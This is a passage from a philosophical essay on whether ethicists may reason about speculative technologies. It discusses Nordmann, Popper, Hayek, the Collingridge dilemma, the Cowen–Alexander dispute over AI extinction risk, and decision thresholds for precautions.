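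This is good evidence about public concern but weak evidence about research. A philosopher who works on immortality for a year can't work on deep-brain stimulation during that time, and a funding agency has a limited budget. If a hundred people study the ethics of nanotechnology, it seems sensible for five of them to think about thought-reading implants, but Nordmann has a point if eighty of them do. Either way, scarcity matters for how research effort is divided, and it gives nobody a reason to avoid discussing distant technologies in casual conversation.

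### Replies to Nordmann

The criticism led to a more careful debate about how far ethics depends on knowledge of the future. Grunwald's *Explorative Nanophilosophy* cites a 2008 reply by the philosopher Rebecca Roache as part of this debate. Roache argued that if ethicists avoided every scenario that seemed too speculative, scientific progress would lack ethical guidance and some of the most important projects in ethics would have to stop. The lack of guidance is made worse by the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people can change a technology most easily when they know least about its effects.

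She concluded that speculation was a red herring and that ethicists should ask what is most valuable. A very unlikely event may deserve more attention than a likely one if its stakes are high enough, which is the idea behind expected loss. A rule that admits only "credible" threats could therefore exclude some risks that an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would include. She was right that likelihood alone is a bad way to choose topics. But her approach still needs some estimate of likelihood, since a disaster that cannot happen deserves no attention. Nordmann complained that ethicists were leaving this estimate out.

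Arguments from high stakes can also rule out too much. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), the philosopher Hansson examines what he calls mere possibility arguments, which hold that nobody should do A because A can lead to B and B would be terrible. These arguments are sometimes good. If a visitor to a weapons factory puts a new pistol to his head as a joke, the possibility that it is loaded is reason enough to stop him. But almost any action could conceivably lead to a disaster, and so could not taking it. A new drug might have lethal side effects, and a patient might die without it. People who act on whichever possibility somebody mentions will be led by whoever is most passionate or has the most money.

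Hansson recommends using science to dismiss some possibilities, such as the danger from polywater, a supposed new form of water. In 1969 some people feared that it would convert all natural water into itself and end life on earth. Chemists found its alleged properties highly implausible, and researchers soon showed that it did not exist. This supports Nordmann's demand for credible conditions, though chemists could reject the scenario only because somebody had proposed it.

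Several later writers defend speculation that does not claim to forecast anything. Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, draws on the history of environmental ethics to argue that such speculation can bring out neglected values and let people raise questions that would otherwise go unasked. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, give the example of artificial placentas, which cannot yet replace pregnancy. Scholars have imagined them in today's hospitals and asked who could freely choose to use one and who would face pressure, which has drawn attention to existing racial inequalities in maternity care. Nordmann does not object to this use. He says philosophers can take a scenario seriously enough to learn from it without believing it.

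Urueña (2022, *Responsibility through Anticipation?*) argues that Nordmann's idea of anticipation is too narrow. Nordmann later described anticipation as preparedness based on knowledge of what may come, and argued that it can give people an illusion of control over the future. Urueña answers that prediction is only one use of imagined futures. People can also compare several futures to see what is still open, or examine a company's vision to identify its assumptions. Nordmann himself recommends a very similar way of examining visions, which he calls vision assessment, so the two disagree partly about what the word "anticipation" covers.

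Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) have since made the same argument about AI, applying the phrase "foreshortening of the conditional" to predictions that AI will escape human control. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. One paper, for instance, stipulates that AI will develop motivations as it becomes aware of its own mortality. They want scholars to look instead at the conditions that such futures depend on, including who owns the infrastructure. Their criticism of those papers is fair, but they searched only two journal databases and acknowledge that much of the debate takes place in books, blogs and commentaries. Their review therefore does not show that the arguments published elsewhere are weak.

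Lazar offers a more practical way to separate useful speculation from the rest. He asks ethicists to stay within a "technological horizon", meaning the possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from present technology and institutions. Within it, they should identify features of a system that make a particular harm more likely in the world as it is, rather than predict how everything will turn out. For example, AI agents that act on a user's behalf could make large technology platforms more powerful, because those platforms already control so much of the economy the agents would enter. This claim is conditional and describes a tendency, so people can act on it without believing that the outcome is inevitable.

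Lazar's evidence that such work is useful comes from machine-learning systems that help make decisions about people. Researchers showed early that careless use would discriminate against minorities, and he credits them with limiting the harm. This is plausible but hard to verify, because nobody can observe what would have happened without their warnings. Lazar agrees with Nordmann that looking beyond the horizon is probably a bad strategy in general, but they differ about where the horizon lies. Lazar places transformative AI within it, partly because he expects it to resemble existing systems. Nordmann's own test supports this view. He wrote that people can recognise a reasonable extrapolation by whether it underpins research already being funded, and several companies now openly fund research aimed at superintelligence.

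### A test: speech from the brain

One of Nordmann's examples is a forecast whose date has now passed. He quotes it from the draft minutes of a 2006 workshop on brain–computer interfaces, devices that turn brain signals into commands for a machine. The devices helped paralysed people spell words on a screen by concentrating. According to the minutes, the speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40, and might approach natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann equated 40 bits with five letters, or about one word a minute, whereas people usually speak at around 150 words a minute.

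The forecast did not follow from its own figures. If the speed had kept multiplying by twenty every four years, the devices would have overtaken speech by 2013 and reached more than 35,000 words a minute by 2020. If it had instead kept rising by 38 bits every four years, they would have managed about four words a minute. The phrase "a similar rate of progress" hid this difference and made it possible to include a date in the minutes that neither calculation supports.

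Natural speed did not arrive by 2020 either, so Nordmann was right to distrust the curve. In 2021 Francis Willett and colleagues reported that a paralysed man with electrodes in his brain had written 90 characters a minute, or about 18 words, by trying to move his hand as if holding a pen.

But progress soon became much faster. In 2023 another team led by Willett reported 62 words a minute from a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. The system got about a quarter of her words wrong when choosing from a vocabulary of 125,000. In the same issue of *Nature*, Sean Metzger and colleagues reported 78 words a minute with a similar error rate, but a vocabulary of only about 1,000. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues described a man with ALS whose implant got 97.5 per cent of his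 words right with a 125,000-word vocabulary, though he conversed at about 32 words a minute. These devices still fall well short of ordinary speech in combining speed and accuracy, but 62 words a minute is about 62 times the speed in the minutes, an average increase of roughly 27 per cent a year since 2006.

Nordmann had doubted more than the date. He wrote that no current trend led from controlling a device by concentration to a speech-like communication of thought, because thoughts have meanings and scientists had not found out how to locate meanings in the brain. The engineers did not need to locate them, because when a paralysed person tries to speak, the part of her brain that would move her lips, tongue and larynx is still active. The implant records this activity, software estimates which speech sounds she is attempting, and a language model assembles them into likely words. Nordmann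 was right that this is not reading thoughts, but he underestimated how far engineers could get without reading them.

His doubts about mental privacy have held up less well. He gave the fear that machines would read minds as an example of an "if" turning into a "then", and singled out a 2006 conference where lawyers and data-protection experts discussed protecting brain images as private. In 2023 Jerry Tang and colleagues used a brain scanner to recover the gist of stories that people heard or silently imagined. This is still far from secret mind-reading, because the decoder needed about sixteen hours of recordings from each person, and people could defeat it by thinking about something else.

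In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues reported in *Cell* that when four paralysed people with speech implants imagined saying words, their brain activity resembled the activity when they tried to speak, but was weaker. At best, the implant system correctly identified about three in four imagined words from a large vocabulary. It also picked up some numbers when participants silently counted shapes on a screen, although nobody had asked them to say the numbers in their heads. Someone using such an implant could therefore disclose something they meant to keep to themselves.

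The team tested two safeguards. They trained one decoder to ignore inner speech and respond only when the user tried to speak aloud. They locked another until the user imagined the phrase "chitty chitty bang bang", which the system recognised more than 98 per cent of the time. Nordmann could fairly say that the people who solved the problem were working on an actual device, as he recommended, and that no ethicist in 2006 could have designed their solution. Roache could reply that the question made sense in 2006 and turned out to matter, and that forbidding people to ask it would have been strange. Before the decoder appeared, Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and Colorado extended its privacy law to neural data in 2024.

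A proposal from Oxford holds that the more people have to guess about a technology's features, the more they should confine themselves to theory and hold back from practical recommendations. In 2006, for example, an ethicist could have argued that people with speech implants should decide which of their words the implant transmits. But the ethicist could not have said whether this required a password, a different way of training the decoder or a new law, because that depended on which signals the implant would record and how well it could tell imagined words from attempted ones.

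## Whether the effects of a new technology can be foreseen

The ethicist of 2006 lacked knowledge that nobody had yet, and Karl Popper thought there was no way round this kind of ignorance. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked "historicists", his name for thinkers such as Marx who claimed to have found the laws by which history develops. He condensed his case into five steps, which Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* takes from the book's preface:

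1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for predictions.
5. Therefore historicists are attempting something impossible.

The first premise is easy to accept, and McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, gives the example of antibiotics. McDonough then uses Thomas Malthus to show how the conclusion follows. Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the food supply. He reasoned from the farming he knew and could not allow for fertiliser made from nitrogen in the air, because chemists did not learn to make it until more than a century later.

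Popper supported the second premise by arguing that if knowledge grows, people cannot know today what they will only know tomorrow. He found this argument convincing but conceded that it was not a proof. In another book, he offered a formal proof that no scientist or calculating machine can use scientific methods to predict its own future results.

A critic in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* replies that Popper made the premise true by definition. A teacher can correctly tell his class that they can't know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to, but that doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Likewise, Popper has not shown by logic alone that future discoveries will surprise anyone. The critic is right about the logic, but he would still bet that future discoveries will surprise people, and the past gives him good reason to.

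The argument also conflates predicting that people will learn something with predicting what they will learn. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its planners couldn't have written out the sequence of human DNA, but they expected to have it within fifteen years, and the project finished in 2003. Around 1900, some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set.

Popper claimed less than his third step suggests. He still allowed conditional predictions, and he says in the same preface that his argument rules out forecasts of history only to the extent that new knowledge may influence events. It therefore weakens some warnings much more than others. Someone may invent a better way to seal a dam's foundation, but no discovery is likely to stop fast-moving water from carrying sand. By contrast, a forecast that a machine cleverer than people will kill everyone in 2041,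 or a promise that it will cure cancer, depends almost entirely on things nobody has discovered yet.

### Predicting the wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated Popper's point with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. His friend asks what a wheel is. He describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that nobody will invent the wheel in the future because he has just invented it by describing it.

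The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* explains that MacIntyre was attacking managers and officials who base their authority on the supposed predictive power of the social sciences. He listed four sources of unpredictability in human affairs. The first is "radical conceptual innovation", such as the invention of the wheel. The others are that people can't predict decisions they haven't made yet, that rivals try to outguess one another, and that trivial accidents can change large events.

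To predict exactly what an unbuilt machine will do, a person would have to know in detail how it works, and by then they would be most of the way to building it. If exact predictions were required, few people except inventors could ever discuss the dangers of an invention, and even inventors would have to wait until they had finished. But a useful warning can be less exact. Before the wheel was invented, someone who had seen a loaded sledge run away down a hill could have warned that anything that makes heavy loads easier to move will also make them harder to stop. This is true of carts, lorries and trains, and the person would not have needed to imagine any of them.

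People can also react to a prediction in ways that make it false, a problem astronomers don't have when they predict the motion of planets. McDonough points out that once Marx published his theory of how capitalism would collapse, capitalists could read it and try to prevent the collapse. Some governments did respond to the threat of socialism. In the 1880s Otto von Bismarck introduced sickness and accident insurance for German workers, partly to win them away from the socialists.

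MacIntyre accepted that some of social life is predictable. People keep to timetables, catch more colds in winter, and are all subject to the same laws of nature. Lohse (2025), in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, examines three arguments that social phenomena are unpredictable even in principle, and finds that none succeeds when he compares it with what social scientists actually do. This is a good reason to treat unpredictability as a matter of degree, but it doesn't make exact forecasts any easier.

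### Two nearly equal starting points

Even when people know every rule that governs a system, they may be unable to predict its outcome. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz wanted to repeat part of a computer simulation of the weather. He typed in 0.506 from a printout, but the machine had stored the number as 0.506127. The new run soon looked nothing like the old one, although the equations were identical.

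A much simpler equation, the logistic map, behaves in the same way. Ecologists have used it as a rough model of an animal population that breeds once a year and runs short of food when it gets crowded:

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ (1 − xₙ)

Here xₙ is the population in year n as a fraction of the largest possible population, and r measures how fast the animals breed. Suppose r is 4. One ecologist counts the insects in a field and gets x₀ = 0.2000. Another gets 0.2001. They then apply the same rule year after year:

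| Year | Starting from 0.2000 | Starting from 0.2001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2000 | 0.2001 |
| 1 | 0.6400 | 0.6402 |
| 5 | 0.5854 | 0.5815 |
| 8 | 0.4020 | 0.3708 |
| 10 | 0.1478 | 0.2492 |
| 12 | 0.9999 | 0.7533 |
| 13 | 0.0002 | 0.7434 |

The two forecasts are almost the same for five years, but by year 13 one ecologist expects the insects to have nearly vanished and the other expects the field to be three-quarters full. Because a small gap between two forecasts roughly doubles each year on average, a count a thousand times more accurate would give the ecologists only about ten more years of useful prediction.

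The ecologists can still predict that the insect population will never exceed the maximum. For almost any starting value, it will be below a tenth of the maximum in about a fifth of years and above nine tenths in another fifth, so a farmer can expect both plagues and near-extinctions without knowing when they will come. The ecologists can also predict that if the insects breed more slowly, with r at 2.5, the population will settle at 0.6 from any starting point between 0 and 1, and the error in the census will stop mattering.

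This shows that someone can know exactly how a system works, be unable to forecast it exactly, and still have good reason to worry about it. It does not prove that societies are chaotic in the mathematical sense.

### Knowing the kind but not the particulars

In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), the economist Friedrich Hayek called forecasts of this sort "pattern predictions". They describe the general features of what will happen but not what each part will do. Hayek thought economists could seldom do better, because market outcomes depend on particular facts spread among millions of people, and no observer can collect them all.

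Hayek's example is a ball game between players of about equal skill. Someone who knew the state of every player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at each moment could probably predict the result, but nobody can find these things out. A spectator who knows the rules of various games, however, will soon recognise which one she is watching and know what kinds of action to expect. He insisted that such predictions can turn out false, as hers would if she expected football and the players started hitting the ball with bats.

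Hayek finished his main essay on the subject, *The theory of complex phenomena*, in 1961, about the time Lorenz retyped his number. According to an introduction to a reprint of the essay, researchers on chaos later did what Hayek recommended and predicted patterns of behaviour rather than single events. They can often use a pattern to make a prediction precise enough to test, the introduction adds, such as the point at which orderly behaviour becomes disorderly. In the logistic map, for example, the population stops settling into a regular cycle as r rises past about 3.57.

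Pattern predictions can be poor tests of a theory because several theories may make the same one. In his lecture Hayek warned that high unemployment would follow once inflation slowed. American inflation fell sharply in the early 1980s, and unemployment reached 10.8 per cent in late 1982. Hayek had been right, but Milton Friedman, who had a different theory of inflation and slumps, also expected unemployment to rise for a while. The rise therefore could not show which of them understood the economy better. Popper preferred riskier predictions because a person who makes only vague pattern predictions will be right fairly often and learn little from being right.

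Hayek preferred "true but imperfect knowledge" to a pretence of exactness that was probably false. He feared that if the public expected more from science than scientists could provide, some people would always pretend to provide it. This is a strong objection to demanding exact predictions about a new technology, because the demand excludes careful people who admit they don't have the figures and leaves the discussion to people willing to make them up.

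Hayek's lecture offers less support to people who want governments to act on their warnings. He mainly criticized officials and economists who thought they knew enough to steer an economy, and he expected their attempts to do harm. He could have believed a warning about a new technology and still opposed the regulator's plan for dealing with it, without contradicting himself.

### The chess player's moves

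In chess, a pattern prediction can come with a number. The physicist Arpad Elo devised a rating system in which the difference between two players' ratings gives the stronger player's expected score:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

D is her advantage in rating points. A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. If D is 400, then E is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Over a hundred games she should score about 91 points, perhaps with 86 wins, 10 draws and 4 losses. The statistician Jeff Sonas checked the formula against real games and found that it somewhat overestimates the stronger player's score, which shows that people can test and correct such forecasts.

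Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued in 2008 that a weaker chess player can't predict each move Garry Kasparov will make, because if he could, he could play those moves himself and would be as good as Kasparov. MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster has the same problem, and so does anyone whom Michael Nielsen's critics ask to describe in detail how a superhuman machine would cause a disaster. Yet the weaker player can be confident that Kasparov will win, for the same reason that he can't predict the moves, which is that Kasparov plays better than he does.

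Yudkowsky's Kasparov example is a good argument against the exact-prediction standard, but it doesn't establish that a superintelligent machine would defeat humanity. The chess forecast relies on fixed rules, opposed aims and a record of many earlier games. If the stronger player has to start without her queen, the formula no longer applies. Someone who uses chess to warn about AI is therefore also assuming that people and the machine would want incompatible things, that superior intelligence would decide the contest, and that people could not keep the machine at a large disadvantage.

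### Which effects people can foresee

Forecasters do best where the same thing keeps happening. *Don't Feel Bad If You Can't Predict the Future*, a computing column in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of models that engineers use to predict whether an aircraft will fly or a building will survive an earthquake. These models work because the laws that govern rigid structures will be the same next year. Forecasts about technology often fail because nobody can be sure when people will adopt a device, ban it or use it for something else.

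The column describes an extreme case from 1892, when the American Press Association, for an exhibition in Chicago, asked 74 prominent people to describe the world a century later. They expected railways and pneumatic tubes to be the main forms of transport, governments to be smaller, and trade to end war. None of them foresaw interstate highways, genetic engineering, broadcasting or the computer. Popper would have expected these forecasts to fail about this badly, because they were unconditional and covered everything at once, a hundred years ahead.

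People sometimes predict technology more accurately than the society around it. In Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI*, the philosopher Justin Weinberg discusses a 1950 *Popular Mechanics* article about life in the year 2000. He credits it with anticipating video calls, more plastics and fabrics that were easier to clean, but the article assumed a housewife would still do the cleaning. A reader replied that Weinberg was too generous, because the article had predicted plastic plates that would melt in hot water after dinner and a housewife who would clean her waterproof sofa with a hose. The reader has a point, and it shows how easily people remember a vague forecast as more accurate than it was.

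Forecasters may also predict an event correctly but get its date wrong. In the 1960s researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected that by the 1980s people would commonly buy computing power as they buy electricity. This came true with cloud computing, about thirty years late. In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling a computer from a person after five minutes of questioning. His date was about 25 years too early. In 2012 the column's author thought that computers were not close to doing this but might manage it in a few more years, a better forecast than most people were making.

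People therefore do best with Brey's generic approach, which considers only features that nearly every version of a technology shares. For example, any design of motor car would have put heavy, fast-moving objects among pedestrians and killed some of them. A person in 1900 could have predicted this without knowing whether cars would run on petrol, steam or electricity. Suburbs, out-of-town shops and the politics of oil would have been much harder to predict, because they depended on what millions of drivers, builders and governments later chose to do.

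### Waiting until the answer is clear

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge used the car to explain a dilemma. He wrote that an early British royal commission on motor cars treated the dust they threw up from untarred roads, a nuisance everyone could already see, as the most serious problem. By the time people understood the other effects of cars, they had built their cities and jobs around them.

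The Collingridge dilemma is that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but by the time they know what needs changing, change is hard because users have bought the technology, firms have invested in it, and other technologies depend on it. Rebecca Roache's reply to Nordmann relied on this dilemma.

A rule against discussing inexact warnings makes the dilemma worse. Suppose that correcting a dangerous design would cost £1 million at the start and that the cost doubles every year. If early discussion of the danger leads somebody to run the right test after four years, the correction costs £16 million. If people wait ten years for an exact account of the harm, it costs just over £1 billion. Real costs don't rise so neatly, but the most exact account of a harm usually comes from the people who have suffered it, so insisting on exactness is likely to mean a long delay.

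Critics have questioned both halves of the dilemma. In 2010 Wolfgang Liebert and Jan Schmidt identified Collingridge's assumptions about timing, knowledge and power, and doubted that they suit modern research, where scientists and engineers often work together towards uses they announce in advance. A regulator can already learn something about the dangers from a funding application that promises a swarm of cheap drones. Early control may also be difficult. If a dozen firms in several countries are racing to build the same thing, no single official can change it, even though hardly anyone is using it yet.

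Late control is sometimes possible too, even when an arrangement is deeply entrenched. In a 1955 referendum, about 83 per cent of Swedish voters rejected a switch from driving on the left to driving on the right. Parliament decided on the switch anyway in 1963, and the whole country changed sides one Sunday morning in September 1967. The switch took four years of preparation and hundreds of millions of kronor. It would have been much cheaper when Sweden had only a few thousand cars.

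In a 2019 study, Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek examined comments on YouTube videos about Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera and a small display. They found that people were working out what privacy meant to them as they discussed the device. A technology can therefore change the standards people use to judge it. Someone who predicted every effect of Google Glass exactly might still have been wrong about which effects its users would mind.

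These criticisms reduce the dilemma to a tendency with many exceptions, but they don't justify demanding exact predictions. If Liebert and Schmidt are right that people can know something useful early on, there is even less reason to wait. Since people were bound to make mistakes, Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, rather than trying to forecast better. Following this advice doesn't require exact predictions, but it does require asking early on what might go wrong and how hard it would be to undo.

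### Cowen's radical agnosticism

In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that most living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", with little danger from abroad and no truly radical technological change. He thinks AI will bring such change, and that nobody knows what will follow. When printing began, nobody foresaw that it would lead to the scientific revolution and, with some help from other inventions, the wars of religion. People can predict the short-term effects of such changes imperfectly, he says, but no one is good at predicting even the medium term.

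He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is fairly unlikely. He is distressed to read about people who have argued themselves into believing that AI is a major threat to human existence, because he thinks the arguing gives them an illusion of predictability. The best part of the post is his explanation that it is easier to describe how a society might be destroyed than how its many parts might keep working together. The longer people think about an open future, the more convincing simple, destructive stories will seem, whether or not they are likely.

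He supports technical work on making AI do what people want, and has paid for some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. But he thinks America should "take the plunge", because the old stability is ending anyway, AI offers immense benefits, and China may take the lead if Americans wait.

Weinberg agrees that people should be humble but notes that Cowen himself boldly predicts that AI will overturn most people's lives and that its effects will be as hard to foresee as those of fire. Weinberg adds that uncertainty doesn't make speculation pointless.

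The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander criticises Cowen more bluntly. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he accuses Cowen of arguing that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33 per cent, so he also thought it would probably not happen, but he objects to using uncertainty as the reason for thinking so. He looks for a stronger version of Cowen's argument and rejects three candidates.

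**The fact that very few things have ever threatened to kill everyone is a poor reason to assume, without strong evidence, that AI won't.** Alexander asks the reader to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. It wouldn't be reassuring that no starship has ever killed humanity, because none has ever come here before. The conclusion also depends on which record people choose. About a hundred major inventions have come along, and none has wiped out humanity. But about a dozen times a cleverer species has followed an earlier human-like one, and the earlier one has always disappeared. The second record is a poor guide to AI, since *Homo habilis* did not design *Homo erectus*, and Alexander offers it mainly to show how easily people can pick a record that suits them. The first has a flaw he doesn't mention, which is that nobody would be around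 to count an invention that had killed everyone.

Alexander rejects the argument that extinction must be unlikely because it is only one of many possible outcomes. The argument works only if all the outcomes are equally likely, he says, and nobody has shown that they are. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders, or they might all be dead. Someone who lists a hundred such possibilities, one of which is that the aliens kill everyone, could put the danger at 1 per cent, then halve it by thinking of another hundred.

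Alexander says that when people can't prove something either way, they have to make their best guess, not assume it has no chance of happening. He compares this assumption to the early days of Covid-19, when some people took a lack of evidence that the virus spread between humans as evidence that it didn't, though no one had yet done the studies.

### What follows from knowing nothing

Alexander is right about all three readings, but there is a better defence of Cowen. In a 2006 paper, *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism*, Cowen considered the objection that nobody can judge an action by its results, because the distant results are unknowable. He answered that people should still choose actions whose immediate benefits are large. If nobody can tell whether the distant effects of AI will be good or bad, perhaps people should treat those effects as cancelling out and decide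 based on the nearer benefits.

This would be a real reason to go ahead, and it doesn't depend on the idea that ignorance makes AI safe. But the unknown effects cancel only if the good and bad ones are about equally likely and equally large, and Cowen needs an argument for that claim about the distant future. It is hardest to believe that they cancel when one possible effect is extinction, because people can correct most mistakes afterwards but not that one. His other reasons also depend on forecasts that AI will bring immense benefits, that it could extend American power, and that countries won't manage to cooperate. He may be right about each, but someone who believes that no one can foresee the medium term should doubt these forecasts as much as a forecast of doom.

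Alexander is wrong to say, at the end of his post, that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. His example is "are bloxors greeblic?" Suppose a bloxor is a thing of unknown colour. By his rule, there is a 50 per cent chance that it is red, a 50 per cent chance that it is blue, and a 50 per cent chance that it is green. These add up to 150 per cent, which is impossible because it can't be more than one of these colours all over. John Maynard Keynes made this objection in 1921, using the colour of a book.

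The rule gives different answers depending on how someone divides up the possibilities. If the listed outcomes are that the aliens kill everyone or don't, the chance of extinction is a half. If the list is that they kill everyone, rule over everyone, trade with everyone or fly past, the chance is a quarter. Alexander found this fault in the second reading of Cowen, which lets someone make the danger seem smaller by listing more outcomes. Someone who wants to be alarmed can also make it seem larger by listing only two.

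Alexander's main point still holds, because he didn't get his 33 per cent from the rule. He used the rule to argue, correctly, that anyone with a low estimate must have some reason for it besides uncertainty. The same is true of a high estimate, or of 50 per cent, because no one can get a number from total ignorance. People are rarely that ignorant about a technology, since they usually know something about how it works, who is building it and what similar things have done.

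Cowen has since asked for a formal model of the risk. In a May 2023 interview on the podcast EconTalk, he complained that people had talked seriously about extinction from AI for some twenty years without producing a single model of it, while researchers on climate change and Covid-19 had built many models and tested them against data. This request is reasonable and much milder than a demand for exact predictions, but it is hard to reconcile with radical agnosticism. If no one can foresee these futures, a formal model would only make them look more predictable than they are.

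He has also become more willing to make forecasts. In April 2025 he wrote that he considered OpenAI's model o3 to be artificial general intelligence. By then he was also arguing that AI would transform the economy slowly, and he suggested it might add about half a percentage point a year to growth, which would make the economy about 16 per cent larger after thirty years than it would otherwise have been. The forecast is sensible because it gives a rough size without inventing details, but it concerns the medium term, which he had said in 2023 nobody was good at predicting. If he can offer a best guess about growth over several decades, other people can offer theirs about catastrophe, and he can ask how they arrived at it.

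## Weighing a hazard without an exact prediction

Cowen's growth figure is useful though inexact, and risk analysts take the same view of estimates of harm. To decide whether a precaution is worth taking, a person needs to know roughly how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and what the precaution would cost and achieve. These estimates can often be very rough without changing the decision.

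### How likely is likely enough

Call the probability of a harm p and the loss it would cause L. A precaution costs C and removes a fraction e of the chance of harm. Without it, the expected loss is pL. With it, the owner pays C and still faces an expected loss of (1 − e)pL. The precaution is therefore worth taking if

C + (1 − e)pL < pL

which simplifies to

p > C / (eL)

The action threshold is the probability of harm above which a precaution is worth its cost. If $10 million of work on a dam would halve the chance of a failure costing $5 billion, the threshold is $10 million divided by half of $5 billion, or 0.4 per cent. The owner only needs to know whether the chance of failure is above 0.4 per cent, not when the dam will fail or whether the chance is 3 per cent or 4.

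The engineer put the chance of failure between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 330 a year. If the $10 million pays for keeping the reservoir low for a single year, her whole range is below the threshold and the owner should not spend the money. If it pays for a drain that lasts twenty years, the relevant figure is the chance of failure over those twenty years, roughly 1 to 6 per cent, and the whole range is above the threshold. Her highest estimate is six times her lowest, but this doesn't change either decision.

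It is hard to say whether a probability is worryingly high until someone specifies a possible response. A doctoral researcher quoted in AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter makes this point about "p(doom)". He thinks people care about the number only because it affects what they would give up to reduce the risk, and that analysts should therefore work out the decision thresholds first.

The formula treats a loss of $5 billion as 500 times as bad as a loss of $10 million, but most people would pay extra to avoid ruin, which is why they insure their houses at premiums higher than their expected losses. It also leaves out that the owner pays for the drain while other people live below the dam. Both considerations usually favour acting at a lower probability than the formula gives.

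### What it is worth to find out

Suppose the engineer can't narrow the chance down. Depending on what is under the dam, it is either 0.1 per cent or 2 per cent, and she thinks these equally likely. Using the same costs as before, the owner faces these expected costs:

| | If the chance is 0.1% | If the chance is 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $5 million | $100 million | $52.5 million |
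| Take the precaution | $12.5 million | $60 million | $36.25 million |
| Find out, then choose | $5 million | $60 million | $32.5 million |

If he has to decide now, he should take the precaution, at an expected cost of $36.25 million. If he could learn the answer first, he would skip the precaution if the chance turned out to be low, and his expected cost would fall to $32.5 million. Finding out is therefore worth up to $3.75 million to him, which analysts call the value of information.

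Drilling is rarely so conclusive. If the test is right nine times in ten, it is worth about $1.4 million. If it is right only four times in five, it is worth nothing, because the chance of failure after a reassuring result would be 0.48 per cent, still above the threshold, so the owner would do the work anyway.

Under the strict standard, the engineer could not tell the owner any of this, so the owner would never learn that a $1 million study might save him more than it cost. But the same reasoning counts against people who respond to every warning by asking for more research. If the chance were either 1 or 2 per cent, the owner should take the precaution in both cases, so paying somebody to find out which would waste money.

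### How much evidence is enough

Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide how much is enough to accept it. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they can't do this without deciding how bad a mistake would be. In his example, a sensible person would want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be, before testing the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

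His point can be put as a threshold too. If K is the harm from releasing a bad product and W is the harm from withholding a good one, a company should release the product when the chance that it is bad is below

W / (W + K)

If releasing a lethal drug would do 999 times as much harm as withholding a safe one, the company should release the drug only if the chance that it is lethal is below 0.1 per cent. If selling bad buckles costs as much as scrapping good ones, the company should sell its buckles if the chance that they are bad is below 50 per cent.

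Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Some philosophers replied to Rudner that a scientist should only report the probability of a hypothesis and let officials decide whether it is high enough. He answered that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is correct, which raises the same problem. But a scientist can reduce the problem by reporting a wide range of probabilities. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

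Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives a more convincing reason to think that scientists can't leave the whole decision to officials. Scientists make many choices before they have any probability to report. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats fed dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Regulators relied heavily on the study, especially on slides of the female rats' livers. Pathologists re-examined the slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and each time they counted a different number of tumours. The seven pathologists in 1990 disagreed so much that they voted, and treated four votes as a consensus. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that count.

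A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth in a rat's liver harmless makes dioxin look safer, and if she is wrong, people may get cancer. If she calls them all cancers and is wrong, companies may spend money on needless controls. The official who reads the final figure can't correct for her choice because he never sees the doubtful slides. The usual remedy is to hide from pathologists which rats got which dose, but in this study the livers of the heavily dosed rats showed other damage, so an experienced pathologist could tell which rats had received high doses.

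The number of rats also affected the result. With only 50 at each dose, a dose that gave cancer to an extra 1 per cent of rats would cause on average half an extra case, too few to notice. When the evidence leaves room for judgement, Douglas wants scientists to consider which mistake would do more harm, but not to see whatever they would like to see.

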